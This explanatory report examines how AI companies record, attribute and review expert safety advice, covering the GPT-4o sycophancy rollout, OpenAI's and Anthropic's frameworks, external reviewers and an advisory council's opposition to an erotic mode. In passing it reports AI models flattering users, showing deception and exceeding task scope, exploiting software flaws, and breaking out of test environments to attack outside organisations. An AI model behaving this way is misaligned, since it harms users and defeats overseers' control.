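# Confidential Advice and Auditable Records in Expert Safety Review of AI Systems

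## What off-record advice and auditable records are

In a safety review of an AI system, experts judge the system's risks and advise the executive, board or official who decides whether to train, use or release it. Some of this advice is off-record, meaning nobody keeps a lasting account of it. Some goes into an auditable record, an account of the evidence, advice, dissent, decision and reasons that someone outside the discussion can later inspect and test. Many arrangements lie in between, from minutes that omit names to files that stay closed for years.

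People disagree about whether off-record advice or auditable records suit safety review better. Those who favour privacy say it makes advisers more willing to say what they believe, including doubts and unwelcome conclusions. Others argue that records make advisers careful and stop decision makers from ignoring or misreporting what they heard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, a pattern that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later and published its own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that same week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a second account in November, in *What OpenAI Did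 when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after the New York Times had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

Engineers first built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Results like these are recorded more or less automatically, but a test that nobody ran leaves no record. OpenAI had no check for sycophancy in its launch process, although it had research under way on related problems. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), a paper on record-keeping for automated decisions about people, uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people responsible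 do not think to record some part of a process. A note of which tests the team considered and skipped would have recorded the missing sycophancy check.

Experts at OpenAI talk with each new model before launch, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Yet OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. These accounts could both be true if the channel was outside the formal testing, but an outsider cannot tell. Neither account gives the number of testers who had doubts or how sure they were. A dated note of each doubt, with the conversation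 that prompted it, would answer these questions.

Expressing a doubt is different from making a recommendation. The testers might have wanted a halt or another week of tests, or they might only have been remarking on something odd. Neither account describes a formal recommendation. This is probably the easiest step to skip, because a conversation can lead straight to a decision. Advisers and executives can then both be right when the advisers say they gave a warning and the executives say nobody asked them to stop.

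OpenAI said it had to choose whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. According to the newspaper, performance metrics took priority, and the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had by then become an important measure inside the company. Users' approval of the update and their more frequent return to the chatbot are different reasons for a launch, and only a statement of reasons written at the time of the decision could show how much weight each carried. Such a statement would also identify who made the decision, since OpenAI's account says only "we".

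The later inquiries had to rely on whatever evidence survived. The company's review took days, the newspaper's took months, and the courts are now involved. By February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breaks or, in at least one case, killed someone else, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. According to the same article, management overrode an internal team's warning because engagement metrics took priority. That claim is slightly firmer than what either earlier account contains, as tends to happen when nobody can check an original record.

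After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. A tester's impression can now stop a release, so how such impressions are recorded matters more than it did. The public account is also incomplete when a company decides against a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed the scope of its tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports the findings and the decision, but not what the safety staff recommended or whether anyone disagreed.

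### Four choices about a record

Record-keeping involves four separate choices: whether a record exists, whether it names the speakers, who may read it, and when. People who argue about transparency often misunderstand each other because one is thinking about whether a record exists and the other about who may read it. A company could, for example, keep a full transcript with every name in it and show it to no outsider for twenty years.

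The best-known arrangement for confidential discussion, the Chatham House Rule, settles only some of these. The London think tank Chatham House adopted it in 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the American research institute RFF. Participants in a meeting under the Rule may use what they learn there, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else attended. The Rule is weaker than many people assume, because it allows participants to take notes and to repeat the substance of a remark to anyone immediately. Chatham House holds most of its own meetings on the record, invokes the Rule occasionally, and keeps "off the record" as a stricter option for when the Rule does not give enough protection.

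Unattributed advice is a wider category than advice given under the Chatham House Rule. It includes any advice that people may record or repeat without naming the person who gave it. Minutes of unattributed advice can still list everyone who attended, which the Rule would not allow. Sealed minutes usually name the speakers and protect them by limiting who can read the minutes. Sealing is often combined with delayed release, which means publishing the minutes after a fixed period or a specified event.

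| Arrangement | Does a record exist? | Does it name speakers? | Who may read it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-record talk | No lasting one | No | Nobody | Never |
| Chatham House Rule | Optional; participants may take notes | Not in anything that leaves the room | Anyone a participant chooses to tell | At once |
| Unattributed minutes | Yes | No, though they may list who attended | The organisation, or the public | Usually soon after the meeting |
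| Sealed minutes | Yes | Usually | A few authorised people; later perhaps everyone | On a set date or event |
| Public transcript | Yes, close to word for word | Yes | Everyone | At once, or after a delay |

Two of these settings are hard to reverse. An organisation cannot minute a conversation that everyone has half forgotten, or withdraw a transcript that the public has read. Sealed minutes keep the most options open, because the organisation can later unseal them or remove the names. This flexibility is useful, but it also gives advisers a reason to distrust sealed minutes, since whoever controls access may change the terms.

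Leaving names out of a record does not always keep speakers anonymous. If a panel has only one virologist, it is obvious who made an unattributed remark about viral evolution.

A record is also not always useful. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete record can mislead readers about where a problem lies. Indiscriminate recording can bury the relevant part and raise worries about surveillance. They propose first deciding who will need the account and for what, then recording what those people need. Redaction, the removal of passages before a wider audience sees a document, lets one record serve two sets of readers.

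### Who gives the advice

The bodies that advise on AI safety differ in what they can see and in whom they depend on.

Internal committees consist of employees, who can have the fullest access to a model and its test results and who work for the people they advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, so the group's records have a natural first reader other than their author and the decision maker.

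An outside advisory council consists of specialists whom the company does not employ full-time. OpenAI has one on mental health and human-computer interaction. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company planned to ask it how erotic conversations with the chatbot might affect users' well-being. Such a council advises on a subject, whereas an external reviewer, an outside person or organisation with access to confidential material, assesses a company's own safety claims.

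METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times. To review a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, METR (2025) received the draft in both redacted and unredacted form and obtained further evidence in writing and orally. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) drew on five passages left out of the public version of another Anthropic report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing further that mattered to its conclusions. The public can thus learn from someone who has read the redacted passages whether they would affect the conclusions.

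Anthropic's side of the 2025 exercise is also unusual because the company's risk assessment is signed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put their names to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and so did the two employees who reviewed it internally. Some experts inside AI companies, then, will sign a safety judgement that anyone can read. This report found the risk to be very low, however, so it is less clear whether they would sign a damning one as readily.

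Government panels tend to have the most explicit rules about records. Britain's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), which covers all kinds of scientific advice, calls for a committee's secretariat to leave a clear audit trail of how members reached their decisions. The secretariat keeps successive drafts of any text that goes through several meetings. Sensitive material can go into a closed annex. A member who thinks the committee's methods are not rigorous enough can raise this with the chair and then with a senior official, and can ask for any remaining concern to be recorded. The chair of the UK Food Standards Agency's Science Council must ensure that minutes record the decisions and, where appropriate, individual members' views.

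### The argument for candour

The GPT-4o case suggests how strong this argument can be. Test scores are recorded whether or not anyone speaks up, but an adviser can add a judgement that the scores do not yet support. In April 2025 that judgement was right and the scores were misleading. If every such concern had to go on the permanent record with a name attached, a sensible tester might wait until she could defend hers, and by then the model would be out. The minutes would accurately show a thorough review with no objections and no trace of her doubts. Visibility may also push people towards the view they think others expect (the conformity effect), so that even those who speak say less than they believe. On this account, the frank conversation would still take place, but outside the review, and would not help people who read the file.

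"Fear of speaking" covers at least five fears, and they call for different protection.

An employee may fear the employer. Some people spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries anonymously because they were afraid of losing their jobs. Sealing a record from the public doesn't protect them, because their employer can still read it. Other advisers fear their peers. A tester who has only a hunch, when his colleagues have good numbers, risks looking foolish in front of them. Speaking off the record doesn't help, because they still hear him. He would need a way to give his view without his colleagues knowing it was his.

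Experts' fear of the public is well documented outside AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government published advice and minutes from SAGE, its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Stuart Wainwright, who directed the office that runs the group, told the UK's Covid inquiry that publication had led to greater abuse of scientists, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Some members needed counselling and security advice. Leaving out names or delaying publication would address this fear, and the record could stay complete.

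Advice is harder to keep confidential from courts. The British *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* notes that negligent scientific advice can lead to civil liability. A company may also worry that an adviser's written doubts may become the other side's strongest evidence in a lawsuit. Legal privilege stops opponents from demanding certain communications as evidence. Where it does not apply, the only sure protection is to write nothing down, so fear of litigation directly affects whether a record exists.

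The last fear is that a record could reveal hazardous details. OpenAI found that an earlier Astra model had discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws during testing. The company was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). A public transcript of the experts' discussion of those flaws could have helped an attacker exploit them. Redacting the details would have addressed this risk without making the experts anonymous.

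### The argument for accountability

Someone who hears advice in private controls what happens to it. He can ignore it, pass on a softened version, or claim that it supported him when it did not, and his advisers can contradict him only by breaking a confidence. The advisers escape scrutiny too, because nobody can hold them to a forecast that nobody wrote down. Nobody outside the room can check whether the advice was as candid as promised. A record changes everyone's incentives, and advisers who expect a later reader may also prepare better (the discipline effect).

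Cobbe and colleagues use the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor gives an account to a forum, and the forum can discuss it and impose consequences. Without the account, the forum has nothing to discuss. The forum may be a parliament, a court, a regulator, a professional body or the public.

The simplest use of a record is to check what people said. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. The New York Times read the messages, so its report, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*,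 could describe both the warning and the reply. A company spokesman responded that OpenAI takes such reports seriously. If the employees had raised the matter over lunch, readers would have had to rely on each side's memory of the conversation.

Learning from testers' intuitions requires a record of many cases. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025. If its testers had logged every time a model felt off, the company could have counted how often a real problem followed and how often none did. People remember the warnings that came true, but a log would also have included the false alarms. It would not have needed names or outside readers.

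Assigning responsibility requires names, at least the decision maker's. An expert may have missed a danger, or an executive may have heard about it and gone ahead anyway. Without a record of the advice, outsiders cannot tell which of these mistakes was made.

The remaining use is to protect the advisers. British ministers said repeatedly during the pandemic that they were "following the science". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), found that such phrases and the lack of transparency about the economic and social advice ministers also received together gave the misleading impression that decisions rested on SAGE's advice alone. The Inquiry thought this impression may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts suffered. These experts advised the same government, in the same years, as those who were abused because their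 minutes were published.

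## What AI companies' own rules say about recording safety advice

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that explains how the company judges the most serious risks of its models and who decides whether to go ahead. Both promise to write down the reasoning behind these judgements. They promise much less about the disagreements beforehand, and neither requires a record of who gave which advice.

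The rules also apply to a limited set of decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nine days later, OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The framework does not track flattery, and it covers incremental updates when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Even full compliance would therefore probably not have produced a record of the testers' doubts.

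OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers a wider range of harms, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation, which OpenAI describes mainly as influence operations and election interference. A chatbot that praises its users too much would still be hard to fit under the framework.

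### From OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to its board

Before OpenAI releases a model covered by its Preparedness Framework, it runs automated tests of the capabilities the framework tracks. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. These observations could include a tester's hunch, if whoever compiles the report thinks it noteworthy. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report. It can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, which may include consulting outside experts.

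A model that crosses a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or different release conditions.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes every final decision, including which remaining risks to accept. It also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, which it can renew. It can decide without the group because, as OpenAI puts it, the group has no power to "filibuster".

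This last rule sensibly prevents the group from blocking a decision in an emergency simply by failing to meet. OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports made to the group, and the group's decision and reasoning. But if leadership goes ahead without the group, there may be no such reasoning to document, so the decisions executives make with the least advice could also be the least documented.

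The same promise covers the group's reasoning but does not mention the executive's, which leaves a gap when leadership disagrees with the group's advice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap by requiring OpenAI to document its justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is a demanding record, because a later reader can check whether those conditions came about. However, the duty applies only when the company accepts the risk, so a decision to hold a model back, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, needs no equivalent document. The justification also comes from the side that prevailed, and no rule requires OpenAI to report objectors' arguments.

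Dissent inside the group can be lost even earlier. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The framework has no rule on recording votes or minority views, so the file could contain the same recommendation whether the members split almost evenly or all agreed. Members of a British scientific advisory committee, by contrast, can ask for a note of unresolved concerns about its methods. OpenAI's group is free to do the same, and perhaps it does.

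The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI's leadership. It has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can demand reports from leadership. The board can also reverse a decision. These powers are considerable, but someone has to choose to use them, and OpenAI does not commit to sending the committee every recommendation or to telling it when leadership rejects one. If the committee relied on management to report its own disagreements with the safety staff, it might not learn of some of them.

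Employees have a more modest right that might work better in practice. Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. An employee who knew that the group had asked for stronger safeguards could notice if the model was released without them. But the summary need not include the group's reasons, and an employee has to know enough to ask for it. The framework also doesn't state whether employees can ask anonymously.

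OpenAI tells the public less. For major deployments, it promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category, its reasons for the decision, and any other decisive context. It may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so an outsider can read why OpenAI released a model without learning whether its advisers were in favour.

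### Outside experts at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get an independent expert's opinion on the evidence it receives. Any such opinion becomes part of the analysis before the group, so it should be in the documented file. Outside testing of a model's capabilities happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and then finds a suitable tester. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the same optional wording.

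The frameworks give experts no formal way to offer an opinion unless the group asks for one. They also give experts who are asked no stated right to see how the group used their opinion, to correct a summary of it, or to publish it. Confidentiality agreements may settle some of this. An adviser worried about misrepresentation would probably value the right to check a summary more than the right to publish.

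Neither framework mentions OpenAI's standing councils of outside specialists, the Frontier Risk Council and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which the company planned to consult about erotic conversations. The documentation promise covers reports to the Safety Advisory Group, so it would cover a council's advice only if someone included that advice in one of those reports.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

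Anthropic's rules have changed more than OpenAI's in the past year, and the changes make records more important. The first version of its policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place before the next level. An outsider could in principle check such a promise against a list of protections, without knowing what anyone at the company had thought. The third version, released in February 2026, relies much more on argument. Anthropic explains how large it believes the risks are and why the benefits justify them. To judge that argument, a reader needs the evidence and, ideally, the best objections from people with access to it.

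These explanations appear in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, describes how a report is approved. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks for comprehensive internal feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis, and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too. The draft and all the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects the company's plans.

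The two people who approve the report must then promptly share it, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. This is the best protection for dissent in either company's ordinary procedures. An expert who thinks the draft understates a danger can say so in writing, and the objection should reach the board and the trust even if the two approvers might prefer to ignore it. OpenAI has no comparable rule requiring criticism to accompany a recommendation to the board.

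Outsiders' objections are less certain to reach the board and the trust. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both the internal feedback and any available external feedback, but the list of what then goes to the board and the trust includes only the internal feedback. This may be loose drafting, but read literally, the procedure gives the board no right to see a serious warning that a trusted outsider sent to the chief executive.

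Anthropic also does not state whether feedback carries names, how long the company keeps it, or whether staff can submit it anonymously. The feedback could be signed, unattributed, or a mixture. The two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report signed publicly, but the policy does not require this, and feedback on a Risk Report can stay inside the company. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its own AI model's review, headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", but the policy does not require a section for human reviewers' objections.

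Anthropic might argue that AI as a whole poses a high risk but that its own models add little to the danger from competitors' models. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This extra step seems well placed, because almost any company could make the same argument about almost any model.

A report written every few months cannot record each decision as it happens. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but for some models it uses only internally, it may give its account later. In the next Risk Report, the company must explain how it reached its earlier decisions and whether they still look reasonable. This review is useful, but its value depends on notes made at the time, and the policy has no rule about keeping them.

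### Redaction and the 200 readers

The public sees a redacted version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic lists four reasons for removing material, but leaves room for others: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Since July 2026, the company has had to disclose the existence of each redaction. It also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justifications will often be very general.

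As a second safeguard, at least 200 employees must receive the final report with nothing removed. They will be able to raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the company's conclusions. This is a clever arrangement because many of them presumably know the subject and could spot a misleading redaction.

It is also a retreat from the previous rule, under which all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted report. They now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to spread through a growing company. The worry is reasonable, but an internal critic would need that material information. The policy does not state who picks the 200, or whether they must include the people who criticised the draft.

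Anthropic also plans to record far more about its own work once AI can greatly speed up AI research. In what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, it would log all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The logs might later show that a team knew of a danger months before the Risk Report mentioned it. They might also make researchers hesitate to share tentative doubts with colleagues in writing. Anthropic leaves open whether safety discussions count as critical development activity and who may search the logs for anything other than misconduct.

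OpenAI's interest in permanent logs is mostly in recording what AI systems do. Its list of possible safeguards against a misbehaving model includes a database of AI agents' actions that nobody can edit, but it has no matching rule for records of human advisers' recommendations.

### Anonymous reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report breaches of their safety frameworks. OpenAI tracks and investigates these concerns under a separate policy. Anthropic's rules are more detailed. Staff can report anonymously or by name and can choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer's conduct, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic documents each report and its findings, protects the person who made the report from retaliation, and updates the board every quarter on all reports,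 including those it could not substantiate.

This combination is unusual in the two companies' rules because it guarantees a record and lets the speaker stay unnamed. Including unsubstantiated reports also helps, because a board that heard only about proven breaches could not notice that the company kept dismissing the same complaint. Anthropic (2026) also published an updated reporting policy in March 2026, according to the version history on its policy page. The policy lets employees who are unsure whether something is a violation ask informally before accusing anyone.

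But the channel is for breaches of the policy, and most safety doubts are not about breaches. Suppose an expert believes that the company followed every step and still reached the wrong answer about a model. She has no violation to report, so her doubt belongs in the internal feedback, where the policy doesn't guarantee her anonymity. The policy therefore gives stronger protection to complaints about procedure than to the judgements that a safety review exists to collect.

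Anthropic also promises not to bind current or former employees to agreements that would stop them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause must allow such concerns, and people must be free to disclose that the clause exists. The promise does not require the company to keep any record of what employees said while they worked there.

### When an outside review is mandatory

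Anthropic's policy requires the company to obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The public version counts as significantly redacted if someone who reads only that version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make the finding about redaction.

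The first condition became a practical question in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A document dated the day before states that Anthropic does not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

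The policy allows for this. Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. But the rule on external review depends on a model crossing the threshold. Anthropic could therefore conclude either that its next heavily redacted report needs an external review, or that no review is mandatory until it identifies a particular model that has crossed it. A table near the start of the policy supports the first reading, because it lists external review among the company's plans for this threshold and does not mention redaction. However, according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The filing described the company as still evaluating the implications.

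The trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, at any time. Since April 2026 it has also had to approve the choice of reviewers, on which Anthropic consults the board. A reviewer must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals who conduct the review, and their superiors, must not have close personal ties with Anthropic's staff. The policy also excludes teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. This is a thoughtful condition, because a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic still proposes the candidates, and experts cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worried about independence when companies choose their own examiners.

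Reviewers see almost everything, because Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to preserve its legal rights. It may not withhold material just because it is sensitive. The reviewers then address whether the report has enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and how the company could reduce the risks. They also judge the redactions, including whether any of them matter to their disagreements. No other rule in the two companies' frameworks requires an adviser's disagreement to appear in a public document.

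However, the disagreement may come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved it. The company hopes eventually to complete external reviews before the board and the trust consider the report. Until it does, external reviewers can more easily expose a bad decision than prevent it.

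### What reviewers may publish

Reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. Anthropic promises not to restrict anything else they publish, including complaints about its conduct during the review.

The trust can also ask for a private review. The policy applies the same procedures to private reviews as to public ones, but those procedures include a written report that becomes public. Anthropic does not explain who would read a private review, whether the company would disclose that one had taken place, or whether the reviewer could later speak about it. The trust might get franker advice from a private review than from a published one, but the company might also be able to say that outsiders had examined its report without revealing what they thought.

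The terms Anthropic has offered outside evaluators do not always match the written policy. According to Reuters, the company described three tiers of access in October 2026. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR was the only organisation in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's.

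Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set for people who evaluate frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. First-tier evaluators don't have that freedom to publish. This could matter in a mandatory review, because the policy lets Anthropic divide a report among several specialists as long as every section has a reviewer. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit and first-tier evaluator, was already reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. If a first-tier evaluator were the only reviewer of a chapter in a mandatory review, Anthropic could block criticism of that chapter. The policy's promise of free publication should rule this out, so Anthropic would first have to offer that evaluator better terms.

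METR's terms with Anthropic changed within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. Under the terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so.

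Third-tier access also lets advice leave the company without going through the Risk Report. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged information. An employee with a doubt can thus raise it with an outsider who is free to publish a conclusion. However, METR may never see a warning that the company has treated as privileged legal advice.

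### The rules side by side

"Not stated" in this table means that the framework contains no rule on the point. The company may still have an internal practice.

| Advice or decision | Record required? | Dissent recorded? | Names kept? | Readers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Yes, with reasoning | Not stated | Not stated | Leadership; the board's committee if it asks; staff can request a summary | Not required |
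| OpenAI: acceptance of a model's risks | Yes, a justification | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Reasons for major releases, sometimes redacted |
| OpenAI: outside expert's opinion | Yes, if the group asks for one | Not stated | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Yes, every three to six months | Not required in the report | Not stated | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board, trust, at least 200 staff | Yes, with redactions marked |
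| Anthropic: internal feedback on the report | Yes, it accompanies the report | Yes, if staff write it | Not stated | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board, trust | Not required |
| Anthropic: report of a policy breach | Yes, with findings | Not applicable | Reporter may stay anonymous | Chosen recipients; board receives quarterly updates | Optional, for serious substantiated cases |
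| Anthropic: public external review | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Not stated | Everyone | Yes, without confidential details |
| Anthropic: private external review | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |

### Whether the companies follow their rules

Written rules show what a company promised, but some companies' checks on those promises are stronger than others. About once a year, Anthropic has an outside party assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. OpenAI assesses its *Frontier Governance Framework* itself, at least every 12 months, and promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU's code of practice. An outside check is better than a self-assessment, but Anthropic's covers only procedure. The reviewer can confirm that the chief executive received the internal feedback, but need not assess whether he was right to overrule it.

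Companies sometimes break their own rules, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls, which it still lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced some specified tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, a weakness that an internal report had already disclosed. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls posed more than a minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

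Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list. But the lapses on it were ones that paperwork reveals, since test results are dated and a missing technique shows up in the methods. If a manager had persuaded an expert to leave an objection out of her written feedback, the file would have looked complete, and neither internal nor outside reviewers would have had any reason to ask about it.

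## Reported cases of confidential advice and review at AI companies

Published rules describe how companies should handle safety advice, but outsiders know much less about how companies have handled it in practice. Most of what they know comes from a few disputes. Two of these were at OpenAI, and reporters reconstructed them from people and documents inside the company. At Anthropic, outside reviewers published their own criticisms. In an older dispute at the police-equipment company Axon, advisers spoke publicly under their own names.

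### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The post surprised Altman's staff. OpenAI had been convening the council since earlier that year, so its members may have discussed the idea informally, but Altman announced the plan before they considered it as an official body.

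The council's eight members were all researchers or other experts. OpenAI wrote that they would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". In January 2026 OpenAI briefed them on the feature, by then called "adult mode", and they reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

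No minutes or written recommendation from the January meeting have become public, and second-hand accounts leave unclear whether members held a vote or only gave warnings. The Decoder first describes a unanimous vote and then members who "unanimously pushed back". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning. A vote would have given OpenAI a definite recommendation to accept or reject, whereas after warnings alone, executives could more easily say that they had listened and improved the safeguards.

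It is also uncertain whether the members objected to any erotic mode or only to the version they saw in January. Better age checks might have addressed their worry about minors but would not have addressed their worry about adults becoming dependent on the chatbot, so they probably objected to more than the age checks.

The public learned of the advice in March, about two months after the meeting, when the Journal published its report. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget names the member who made the remark about suicide, so readers got roughly what the Chatham House Rule would have allowed, the substance of the remark without the speaker's name. But whoever spoke to the Journal chose what to pass on, and a source is more likely to repeat a vivid phrase than a qualification. The other members had no obvious chance to correct the account before it appeared.

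OpenAI responded mostly by describing the product's limits. A spokesperson said that adult mode would produce smut rather than pornography, and the company planned to allow erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video. The Journal had also reported that OpenAI's age-detection system once misidentified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. Applied to all of the roughly 100 million under-age users each week, that rate would let through about 12 million. OpenAI replied that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof. These replies don't answer the council's concern about dependence, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

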